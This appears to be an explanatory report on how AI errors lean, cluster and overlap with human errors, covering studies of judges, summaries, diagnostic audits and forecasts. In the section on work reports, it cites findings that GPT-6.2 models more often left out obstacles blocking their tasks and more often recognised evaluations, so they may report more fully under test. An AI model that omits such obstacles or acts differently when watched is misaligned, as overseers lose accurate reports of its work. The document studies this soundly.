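The same experiment did not confirm that the rule improved accuracy by the 15 points the researchers had specified in advance. The measured gain was 14.1 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 29.7. The direction of the errors was clearer than the difference in their number. Hu and colleagues attribute the lean on the charts to the normal orientation of a printed E, but that doesn't obviously explain why the lean reappeared on images without letters.

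The instruction that restricted reasoning did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. In the version without the rule, removing this instruction reduced accuracy on one chart and increased it on another, so someone who tested only one chart could have concluded that the instruction was useful or that it was harmful, depending on the chart. With the rule, removing the instruction made practically no difference on the charts. On the mammograms, removing it from the full prompt cut the number of correct answers from 10 to 6 out of 16 for images pointing down and changed nothing for the other three directions. The researchers acknowledge that a difference of four images is well within chance.

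### Saying "true" too often

Checkers' errors can lean as well. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a test in which 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. When a model counted as accepting a claim if it gave "yes" a probability above 50%, two models both accepted a false claim 30.2% of the time on average. Raising each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as a classifier trained on its internal activity reduced that rate to 13.3%.

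More than half of the false agreement therefore came from where the models set their threshold for accepting a claim. Raising the threshold doesn't make a model better at telling true claims from false ones, and the model will reject some true claims it used to accept. The models answered in one word without reasoning first, so a judge that reasons at length may lean less, or differently.

This kind of lean can be measured without reference answers if claims come in opposite pairs, such as one that calls 61 smaller than 72 and one that calls it larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true. Accepting both means one false acceptance, and rejecting both means one false rejection. If a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, it makes one error of each kind, and they cancel. So across all the pairs,

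false acceptances − false rejections = pairs with both accepted − pairs with both rejected

A model that accepts both claims in 20 of 100 pairs and rejects both in 4 has made 16 more false acceptances than false rejections, whatever the right answers are. The total number of errors remains unknown, because without the right answers we can't distinguish a pair where the model accepted only the false claim from one where it accepted only the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues use the pairs to prove that two models share at least a certain number of errors.

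### Summaries and work reports that look too good

To find which way a text's errors lean, a reader can check what it exaggerates or leaves out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, as when "the treatment helped these patients" becomes "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human writers, and asking the models for accuracy didn't remove the tendency. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Someone who reads twenty summaries that all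 overstate their findings will get the wrong impression of a field, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

Agents can overstate their success by leaving out problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two of the tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

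Measuring skew requires a confusion table that covers both blocked and unblocked tasks and includes invented obstacles as well as omitted ones. An increase in omissions alone doesn't quite measure it, and a test with only blocked tasks can't contain invented obstacles. Agents seem unlikely to invent obstacles as often as they omit them, particularly if training rewards reports that please the reader, but that is a guess until somebody counts both.

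The measured rate may also be too low, because a model that recognises a test might report obstacles more fully there than in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### What a score below chance means

On a two-option test where each option is right half the time, guessing scores 50% on average, and so does always choosing the first option. A judge that reliably scores below 50% must be picking up something related to the right answer and using it the wrong way round. If a judge reliably scores 30%, reversing all its choices would raise the score to 70%.

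The question of which way errors lean arises with *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The test kept only the comparisons in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Human researchers agree with the labels on an estimated 77% of these pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

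A guessing model would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of √92 / 2, or 4.8 pairs (5.2 percentage points). A score of 41 pairs (45%) is below chance, but a guessing model would score that low or lower about one time in six. To differ significantly from chance in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a low score would have to be 36 pairs or fewer (39%). Because the rerun covered three models, the limit for the lowest-scoring one should be stricter, at about 34 pairs (37%). A score between 37% and 50% gives no good reason to think that the model's judgment is reversed.

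The same arithmetic applies to scores above chance. Fable 5's 60% is about 55 correct pairs. Guessing would get 46 on average, and would miss that average by at least as much, in either direction, nearly 8% of the time. The uncertainty is larger if some proposals appear in several pairs. The test gives stronger evidence that Fable 5 scores below the human figure of 77% than that it does better than guessing.

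If a larger test confirmed a score well below chance, the first step would be to rule out a scoring mistake, such as swapped labels. After that, the most likely explanation would be that the model favours a quality the researchers mark down, such as ambition at the expense of a workable plan. One could check this by comparing the proposals it wrongly prefers with the ones it wrongly rejects.

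## Finding where errors cluster and whether people can foresee it

Even when a reviewer knows which way errors lean, knowing where to look for them depends on whether they cluster in recognisable kinds of cases. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that language models' errors don't cluster this way. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders wrote that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and evenly across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They added that models sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

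The essay claims that AI errors don't cluster, that people can't predict them, and that AI makes them with full confidence. The confidence mainly affects how reviewers react to an error. The first two claims are about where the errors are, and the first can be false while the second is true, because errors may cluster strongly in places where nobody would think to look.

### How to find a cluster and confirm it

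The search for error clusters should start from a random sample rather than from complaints, as when measuring a lean. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures.

Each case then needs labels for topic, length, difficulty and any features of the input that might matter, such as handwriting or a foreign language. It's best to assign the labels before anyone knows which answers were wrong, since someone who has seen the errors may define the groups to fit them.

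The next step is to compare the groups' error rates with what chance would produce. Suppose a shop has checked 1,000 decisions in 20 groups of 50, and the true error rate is 10% in every group. Each group will have 5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1. But with 20 groups, there is a 70% chance that at least one will have 9 or more. So even without clustering, the worst group will often have nearly twice the average error rate.

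A single chi-square test across all the groups avoids this trap. With *O* and *E* now counting the errors in each group, and *p* as the overall error rate, the statistic is

sum over groups of (*O* − *E*)² / (*E*(1 − *p*))

With 20 groups and no clustering, the chi-square statistic averages 19 and exceeds 30 only about one time in twenty. To estimate how much the groups' true error rates differ, one can subtract the variance due to chance from the observed variance. In this example, chance alone gives the error rates a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(8² − 4.2²), or 6.8 points.

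A search through topics, lengths, languages and their combinations will always turn up some group that looks bad, so a suspected cluster needs to be confirmed on new cases. If requests from abroad had 9 errors in 50, the shop could check 100 new ones. If their error rate were only average, it would find about 10 errors, and 18 or more only about once in a hundred tries. Even if the cluster is real, the rate will usually fall somewhat, because the worst group in a search usually ranks worst partly by chance.

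Language models can suggest where errors cluster, with mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions averaged 2.9 to 4.5 on a five-point scale of how well they matched patterns the researchers already knew about. A score of 3 often meant that key aspects were missing. A method that first grouped questions with similar content scored 3.25 at best.

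### Where the errors gather

Some clusters are easy to guess. When Claude read eye charts with the full prompt, Hu and colleagues found 120 of its 122 errors on the line with the smallest letters. Claude made the other two errors in 9,360 readings of the ten lines above it.

Stringham and colleagues looked for clusters of errors in school mathematics, using 4,900 problems that each belonged to one of 49 skills in the US curriculum. They measured a group's *coverage*, which is its share of all the model's errors, and its *error ratio*, which is its number of wrong answers divided by its number of right ones. For example, if 1,000 of a shop's 10,000 refund requests have handwritten receipts, and its assistant gets a third of those wrong but only one in fifty of the rest, there are about 333 errors in the handwritten group and 180 elsewhere. The group's coverage is then 65% and its error ratio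 is 0.5.

The researchers counted a group as worth teaching to users if its error ratio was at least 0.5. For GPT-4o, one skill qualified. It accounted for 11.2% of the errors, compared with about 2% per skill if errors had been spread evenly. For the older GPT-3.5, five skills together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The researchers left out one skill with zero accuracy, which could also mean the scoring was faulty.

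A high error ratio in one area shows clustering only if it is higher than the ratio elsewhere. On another test, GPT-3.5's error ratio exceeded the threshold in every branch of mathematics, so the measure identified mathematics as a whole as a weak spot but didn't single out any branch.

Errors also often cluster in longer inputs. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count how often each of six words occurred in a paragraph. DeepSeek's R1 produced the right counts at least once in five tries for 95% of the shorter paragraphs, but for only 35% of paragraphs roughly three times as long.

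Their other experiment found that errors clustered where few people would expect, on easy questions that resembled famous hard ones. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones pair off and all turn maroon. The models did well on the famous versions and poorly on the easy ones, often repeating steps from the famous solution. When the researchers retold the easy puzzles in a different setting, such as football fans who switch teams, every model did better.

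Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may no longer get such puzzles wrong. But new models don't necessarily make new kinds of errors. Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures in the conversations they studied into eight types, then had three recent frontier models answer the same users. The failures became much rarer, but the mix of types stayed about the same.

### Human difficulty as a guide

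In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on tasks including additions, anagrams and science questions, and used a survey to put the tasks' difficulty on a common scale. As most people would guess, the models were less accurate on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty helped to predict errors. But hardly any model had a range of easy questions on which it was always right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3,913 and 92, and someone who had seen it get the long sums right wouldn't think to check the short one.

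The study didn't cover models that reason at length or use tools, and the results for these models are considerably different. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, each with an error rate from a nationwide group of examinees. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, making only two mistakes, so there is practically no level of difficulty on this exam at which it is unreliable.

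Other models still made enough mistakes to compare. The examinees' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. Some models failed on the problems students found hard, while others with almost the same score failed on problems most students solved. Human difficulty therefore helps predict where models err, but rather weakly for any particular question.

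The correlation between human and AI accuracy can look much stronger when researchers compare whole categories of questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), it was 0.89 between people and the small model Gemma 4 12B across 22 categories of everyday reasoning, though the stronger models in the study resembled people less. Averaging over a category removes much of the variation between individual questions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared performance task by task on deliberately obscured computer code. Correlations with human accuracy were 0.30 to 0.47 for four modest-sized reasoning models and near zero for models without reasoning training.

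Models also miss some easy items for reasons specific to models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word puzzles with spelling constraints, models overlooked words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, though people found them easy and the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

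A more detailed description of the task gives better predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, defined 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. They include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual or long the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then trained a simple program for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model would get a question right, based on these ratings and how easy the answer was to guess.

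The measure of the program's success was AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. If errors were spread evenly over all kinds of questions, no description of a question could predict them better than guessing, so these scores are strong evidence that AI errors cluster.

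Some of this success probably comes from telling easy tests from hard ones. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on one benchmark to 99% on another. Predicting which questions a model will miss within a single test is harder. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that on new benchmarks the predictions got worse mostly for reasoning models. The strongest of these was OpenAI's o1, so the figures may not hold for today's models.

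Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure seems to be the AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for the two models on familiar tasks. AUROC measures how well the program ranks questions by risk, so the share of its predictions that are correct may be different.

### What people expect, and whether they can learn

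A program can predict many failures from 19 ratings, but users don't know those ratings. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports experiments showing that people judge AI by human standards. They treat a failure on a task that people find easy, or a success on one that people find hard, as strong evidence about the system's overall ability. This can lead them to reject a useful system because of one silly mistake, or to trust a system because of an impressive answer.

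In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried their expectations of the AI from one task into the next, as if it were equally good at everything. People who assume this can easily miss errors that cluster in particular tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. The stronger model's successes encourage people to use it more widely, including on questions it gets wrong.

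Stringham and colleagues tested whether teaching helps people foresee a model's errors. Twenty participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. An earlier study found no benefit from similar teaching, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. That measure could miss an improvement in foresight, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone.

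Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The researchers think people applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions, so part of the gain probably came from a general change in people's willingness to use the model. The study had no untaught group for comparison, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. It makes it plausible that people can learn a few clear clusters of errors, but a short list of weaknesses can also mislead them about other questions.

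It may be impossible to teach people to recognize very small clusters of errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance as a landscape with pockets of competence and holes of error, where a small change in wording can move a question from one to the other. AI errors do cluster, but people without data on the particular model often can't foresee where, so Schneier and Sanders' second claim holds up better than their first.

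### Errors that build up within one piece of work

Errors also cluster in time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil later steps in two ways. First, later steps can inherit the mistake. If an agent misreads euro prices as dollars at step 3, every later total will be wrong even if the agent adds correctly. Second, mistakes already in the transcript can make the model more likely to make new ones.

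If each step of a task had the same independent probability *p* of being right, a model would complete *t* steps without error with probability *p*ᵗ. A model that is right on 99% of steps would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and at 99.9% it would have an even chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then showed that the steps are not independent in real models.

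Researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

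Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason. Reasoning may have largely solved this second problem, at least for simple sums, but it can't stop errors from carrying over when later steps need earlier results. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

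Because of this build-up, a thousand steps from a few transcripts tell us less about an error rate than a thousand separate tasks. If each transcript has *m* steps and the errors of any two steps in it have a correlation of *r*, then *n* steps carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 50 transcripts of 40 steps and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 steps are worth about 227, which also matters for planning spot checks. A test for clusters should likewise treat the transcript as its unit, or one bad run could make a whole topic look weak.

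### What a cluster offers a reviewer

Finding one error helps a reviewer find others if the errors cluster, but not if they are scattered. For example, a clerk who notices that the assistant misreads handwritten receipts can check all 1,000 of them and find about 333 errors. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a wrong figure in a transcript can trace it back to the first mistake and recheck everything that depends on it.

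If the errors in a cluster share a cause, one repair may remove most of them, as the rule for working out a letter's direction did on the eye charts. But a cluster can also have several causes. The assistant may misread some receipts because of the handwriting and others because of a faded stamp. So after a repair, the shop should check fresh receipts from the cluster, and a sample of its other requests in case the repair has caused new errors there.

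## Comparing AI and human mistakes on the same cases

Knowing where an AI system's errors cluster helps a reviewer only if the reviewer gets those cases right. The clerk may misread the same handwriting as the shop's AI assistant. To find out how much their mistakes overlap, someone has to test both on the same cases.

### The paired audit

Amoei and colleagues describe such a test for hospitals that are deciding whether to adopt a language model:

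1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan for each case before they see the model's answer.
2. The model answers the same cases from the same information, and nobody changes its version during the audit.
3. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard that they chose in advance.
4. They put each case into one of four cells: both right, only the human wrong, only the AI wrong, or both wrong.
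5. They compare the number of shared errors with the number that chance would produce, overall and for each type of case.

People and models both tend to adopt answers they have seen, so comparing their mistakes requires each to answer without seeing the other's answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Records from that second year can't show which errors they would have made on their own. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

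Their worked example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Human wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong on 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many.

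The error correlation φ is still only about 0.10, because most of the errors are not shared. Clinicians are right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, compared with about 68 if the errors were independent, so they could be useful checkers. But if a hospital multiplied the two error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong, its estimate would be half the true rate.

### Why 1,000 cases may be too few

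Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set its limit on shared errors in advance, for example at 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. In their example, the limit is 0.855% of cases. The model narrowly fails because the 95% confidence interval for shared errors, 0.9% to 2.5%, lies just above that limit.

With these error rates, the whole interval would be above the limit if the audit found 15 or more shared errors, and below it if the audit found 2 or fewer. Any number from 3 to 14 would be inconclusive. Even if the errors were truly independent, the audit would find about seven shared errors on average, and the pair would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, the pair would pass 60% of the time.

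Such comparisons are difficult because the two judges are rarely both wrong on the same case. For tests of this kind, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time would share about 62 errors in 1,000 cases by chance. Finding 20% more shared errors than that would be a difference of about two standard deviations, compared with little more than half of one in the hospital example.

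A hospital could find more errors by auditing harder cases, but the result wouldn't apply to its usual patients. If the audit is inconclusive, Amoei and colleagues recommend that the hospital examine more cases or restrict the model to the types of case where the overlap is low. They also want a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. These errors are even rarer. If 1% of cases involve such harm, 1,000 cases will contain about ten. As far as they know, no hospital has published the four cells for its own clinicians and a model it planned to use.

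### Safety questions

Shi and colleagues ran the largest comparison on AI safety questions, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. The questions included whether an assistant's message is deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are weaker than today's best.

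People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% of the items, only the people were wrong on 15.5%, only Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, and both were wrong on 22.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13.0%, so their errors overlapped a lot. Even so, someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%.

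That perfect chooser's gain over the better of the two sources equals the smaller of the two cells in which only one side is wrong, here 12.7 points, so it is easy to read from an audit. The gain is zero if one side is never right when the other is wrong, however often the reverse happens.

On the held-out test items, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model and at 0.60 between the two models. People were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. On all eight, they got some questions right that both models missed.

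Some of the difference arose because people and Sonnet tended to err in opposite directions. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, and refused only one that people accepted. In reports from a simulated trading agent, Sonnet labelled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, but it also caught four deceptive ones that people missed.

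The 12.7% isn't a typical rate at which people can correct AI. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they dropped some tests of AI monitoring because models already scored about 96%. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to correct. But the raters were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more.

### Why the difference was hard to use

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping raters. Some raters got up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short argument. Others got the question split into subtasks by Gemini, which filled in the answers it was confident about.

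Both kinds of help made people worse at correcting the model. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On the questions each model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 points with Gemini's subtasks. Overall accuracy therefore changed little. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. A company that measured only overall accuracy would miss that people were correcting fewer of the model's errors.

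Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which reply a user preferred. The subtasks often left people little to do. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge.

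These comparisons have weaknesses. The records don't show that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random. On factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters, which may explain much of a 26-point drop in accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions. Two data problems also nearly distorted the results. On one dataset, older records gave the unassisted condition about seven raters per question instead of three, and because larger panels vote more accurately, this made help look harmful. On another, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their format. The researchers corrected both, but a hospital or company could easily make the same mistakes in its own audit.

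AI assistance doesn't always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices were taught to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one experiment, novices who had used AI on earlier diagnoses shared fewer errors with one another when they worked without it. In the other, AI help during training led to more shared errors than AI help during diagnosis. The study measured errors that people shared with each other, so it doesn't show whether they became better at catching the AI's errors.

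Shi and colleagues also tried routing, in which people and the model answer separately and a rule chooses one of the two answers for each question. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and human–model pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever of the two was more accurate alone. Routing did help in some cases. On factual questions, for example, combining unassisted people with Sonnet raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%.

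Routing between AI and human answers helps only if it picks the human answer more often when only the AI is wrong than when only the human is wrong. One rule picked the human answer on 83 more questions than another did, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the same type of rule always picked the AI answer, so it corrected none of the 418 errors that the human answers would have fixed.

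Stated confidence and agreement among human raters were both poor indicators of which answers were wrong. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, compared with 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Agreement between repeated AI answers did not help detect systematic errors. On unsafe robot tasks, the router failed to use 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times.

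### Diagnoses, images and headlines

Doctors can often supply a diagnosis that a model misses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 sets of diagnoses by physicians with those of five models on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed up to five diagnoses per case. Depending on the model, the list left out the correct diagnosis in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30–38% of those.

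That is less than the 51% of all cases in which an individual physician named the right diagnosis, so the physicians' and models' errors were positively related. The errors still differed enough that adding one physician improved every model's results. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same wrong diagnosis first than two models were, so more of their shared errors would show up as disagreements.

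The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old. The editors of the platform that supplied the cases may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real practice. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), a study by an AI vendor, tested newer models on 150 simulated consultations in Polish and found that AI and physician errors still overlapped. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of these every physician who answered missed it too. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent of the AI systems' errors, one would expect at most three or four such cases among the eight.

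On other tasks, people's errors are much less similar to AI's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four models could spot synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation was 0.26–0.34 between people and any one model, but 0.66–0.84 between models. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained small models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The AI and the experts were both right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. Chance alone would produce about 19 shared errors, so their errors were almost independent, though 89 cases are too few to establish this precisely.

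Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, built mixed groups of people and models. Their task was to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups, such as men and women. They measured overlap with the Q-statistic:

Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

Here *a* is the number of cases both judges get right, *d* is the number both get wrong, and *b* and *c* are the numbers only one gets wrong. Q averaged 0.39 in groups of people, 0.86 in groups of models and 0.55 in mixed groups. These Q values aren't comparable with φ values, since in the hospital example the same four counts give a φ of 0.10 and a Q of 0.45.

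Mixing people and models did not by itself improve accuracy. Simple averages of eight judges scored 65.2% for randomly chosen models, 61.1% for people and 64.1% for a mixture. Once the researchers learned how much weight to give each judge on headlines about age, ethnicity or gender, the mixture reached 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for models and 74.9% for people. With models chosen for their high scores on a general knowledge test, the weighted mixture reached 81.3%. Learning the weights required headlines with known answers, and a company may not have known answers for a new task.

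### Forecasts

For forecasts, researchers compare the size and direction of errors instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments.

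A high correlation between forecast errors doesn't necessarily mean that people and AI reason alike. If an event is a toss-up and both forecasters give it a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. The ForecastBench figure also warrants caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, worse than the 0.25 that would result from answering 50% to every yes/no question.

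Byun and Wilder use mathematics to show why correlated errors are a problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the AI's reliability is known, any new information in its forecasts can improve a decision. Otherwise, the person needs a rule that helps whether the AI turns out to be fairly good or barely useful. For a rule that adjusts the human forecast in proportion to the AI's, such a guarantee is possible only if

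*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variance in human forecasts that is noise)

where *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the human and AI errors, and *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. For example, if half the variance in the human forecasts is noise and *δ* is 0.4, *γ* must be below 0.2. When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive *δ* will do. When they are strongly correlated, the AI has to be good or the person has to be bad, and then the AI is closer to replacing the person than to complementing them.

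Telling the model to think differently rarely solved the problem. The researchers tried prompts that asked it, among other things, to argue against the usual view or correct likely human errors. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling from 0.216 to −0.338 on the social science experiments. In that case, the best guaranteed combination of human and AI forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for recalibrated human forecasts alone.

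### Why the overlap differs between tasks

A person's and a model's errors can be correlated just because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and the person and the model each get half of the hard cases wrong and 5% of the others. They work separately, so neither one's mistake causes the other's. Each has an error rate of 9.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.9% of cases. In fact both are wrong on 2.7%, and φ is about 0.21. If each still finds one case in ten hard but no case is hard for both, they are both wrong on only 0.7% of cases, slightly less than if their errors were independent.

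Engineers saw separately written programs fail on the same cases long before language models existed. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1980s with 27 independently written versions of a program. Each version was run on a million tests, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

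Shared difficulty also explains why the models in Zöller and colleagues' study listed a missed diagnosis in 31–51% of cases when one physician had missed it, but in only 17–32% when a group of five had. Combining five opinions removes many individual slips, so the remaining errors are mostly on hard cases. An audit can therefore find that an AI repeats a larger share of a panel's errors than of a single person's.

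Some apparent shared errors come from a wrong answer key rather than a hard case. Shi and colleagues found a transcript labeled innocent in the answer key, although it contained the data theft that the model had described. It makes sense to check the key first, as with errors that several models seem to share.

Models also learn from human writing and can pick up human mistakes. In the headline study, people and 17 of the 18 models were more inclined to believe genuine headlines about good outcomes for white people than those about good outcomes for African Americans. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes.

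But people and models can make the same kind of error on different cases. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fell into categories much like people's, but that the effects of order were weaker and less consistent in models. A doctor, for example, may cling to a first impression of one patient, while a model may give too much weight to whatever comes first in another patient's notes. Both errors are anchoring, but because they affect different patients, the doctor and the model could catch each other's.

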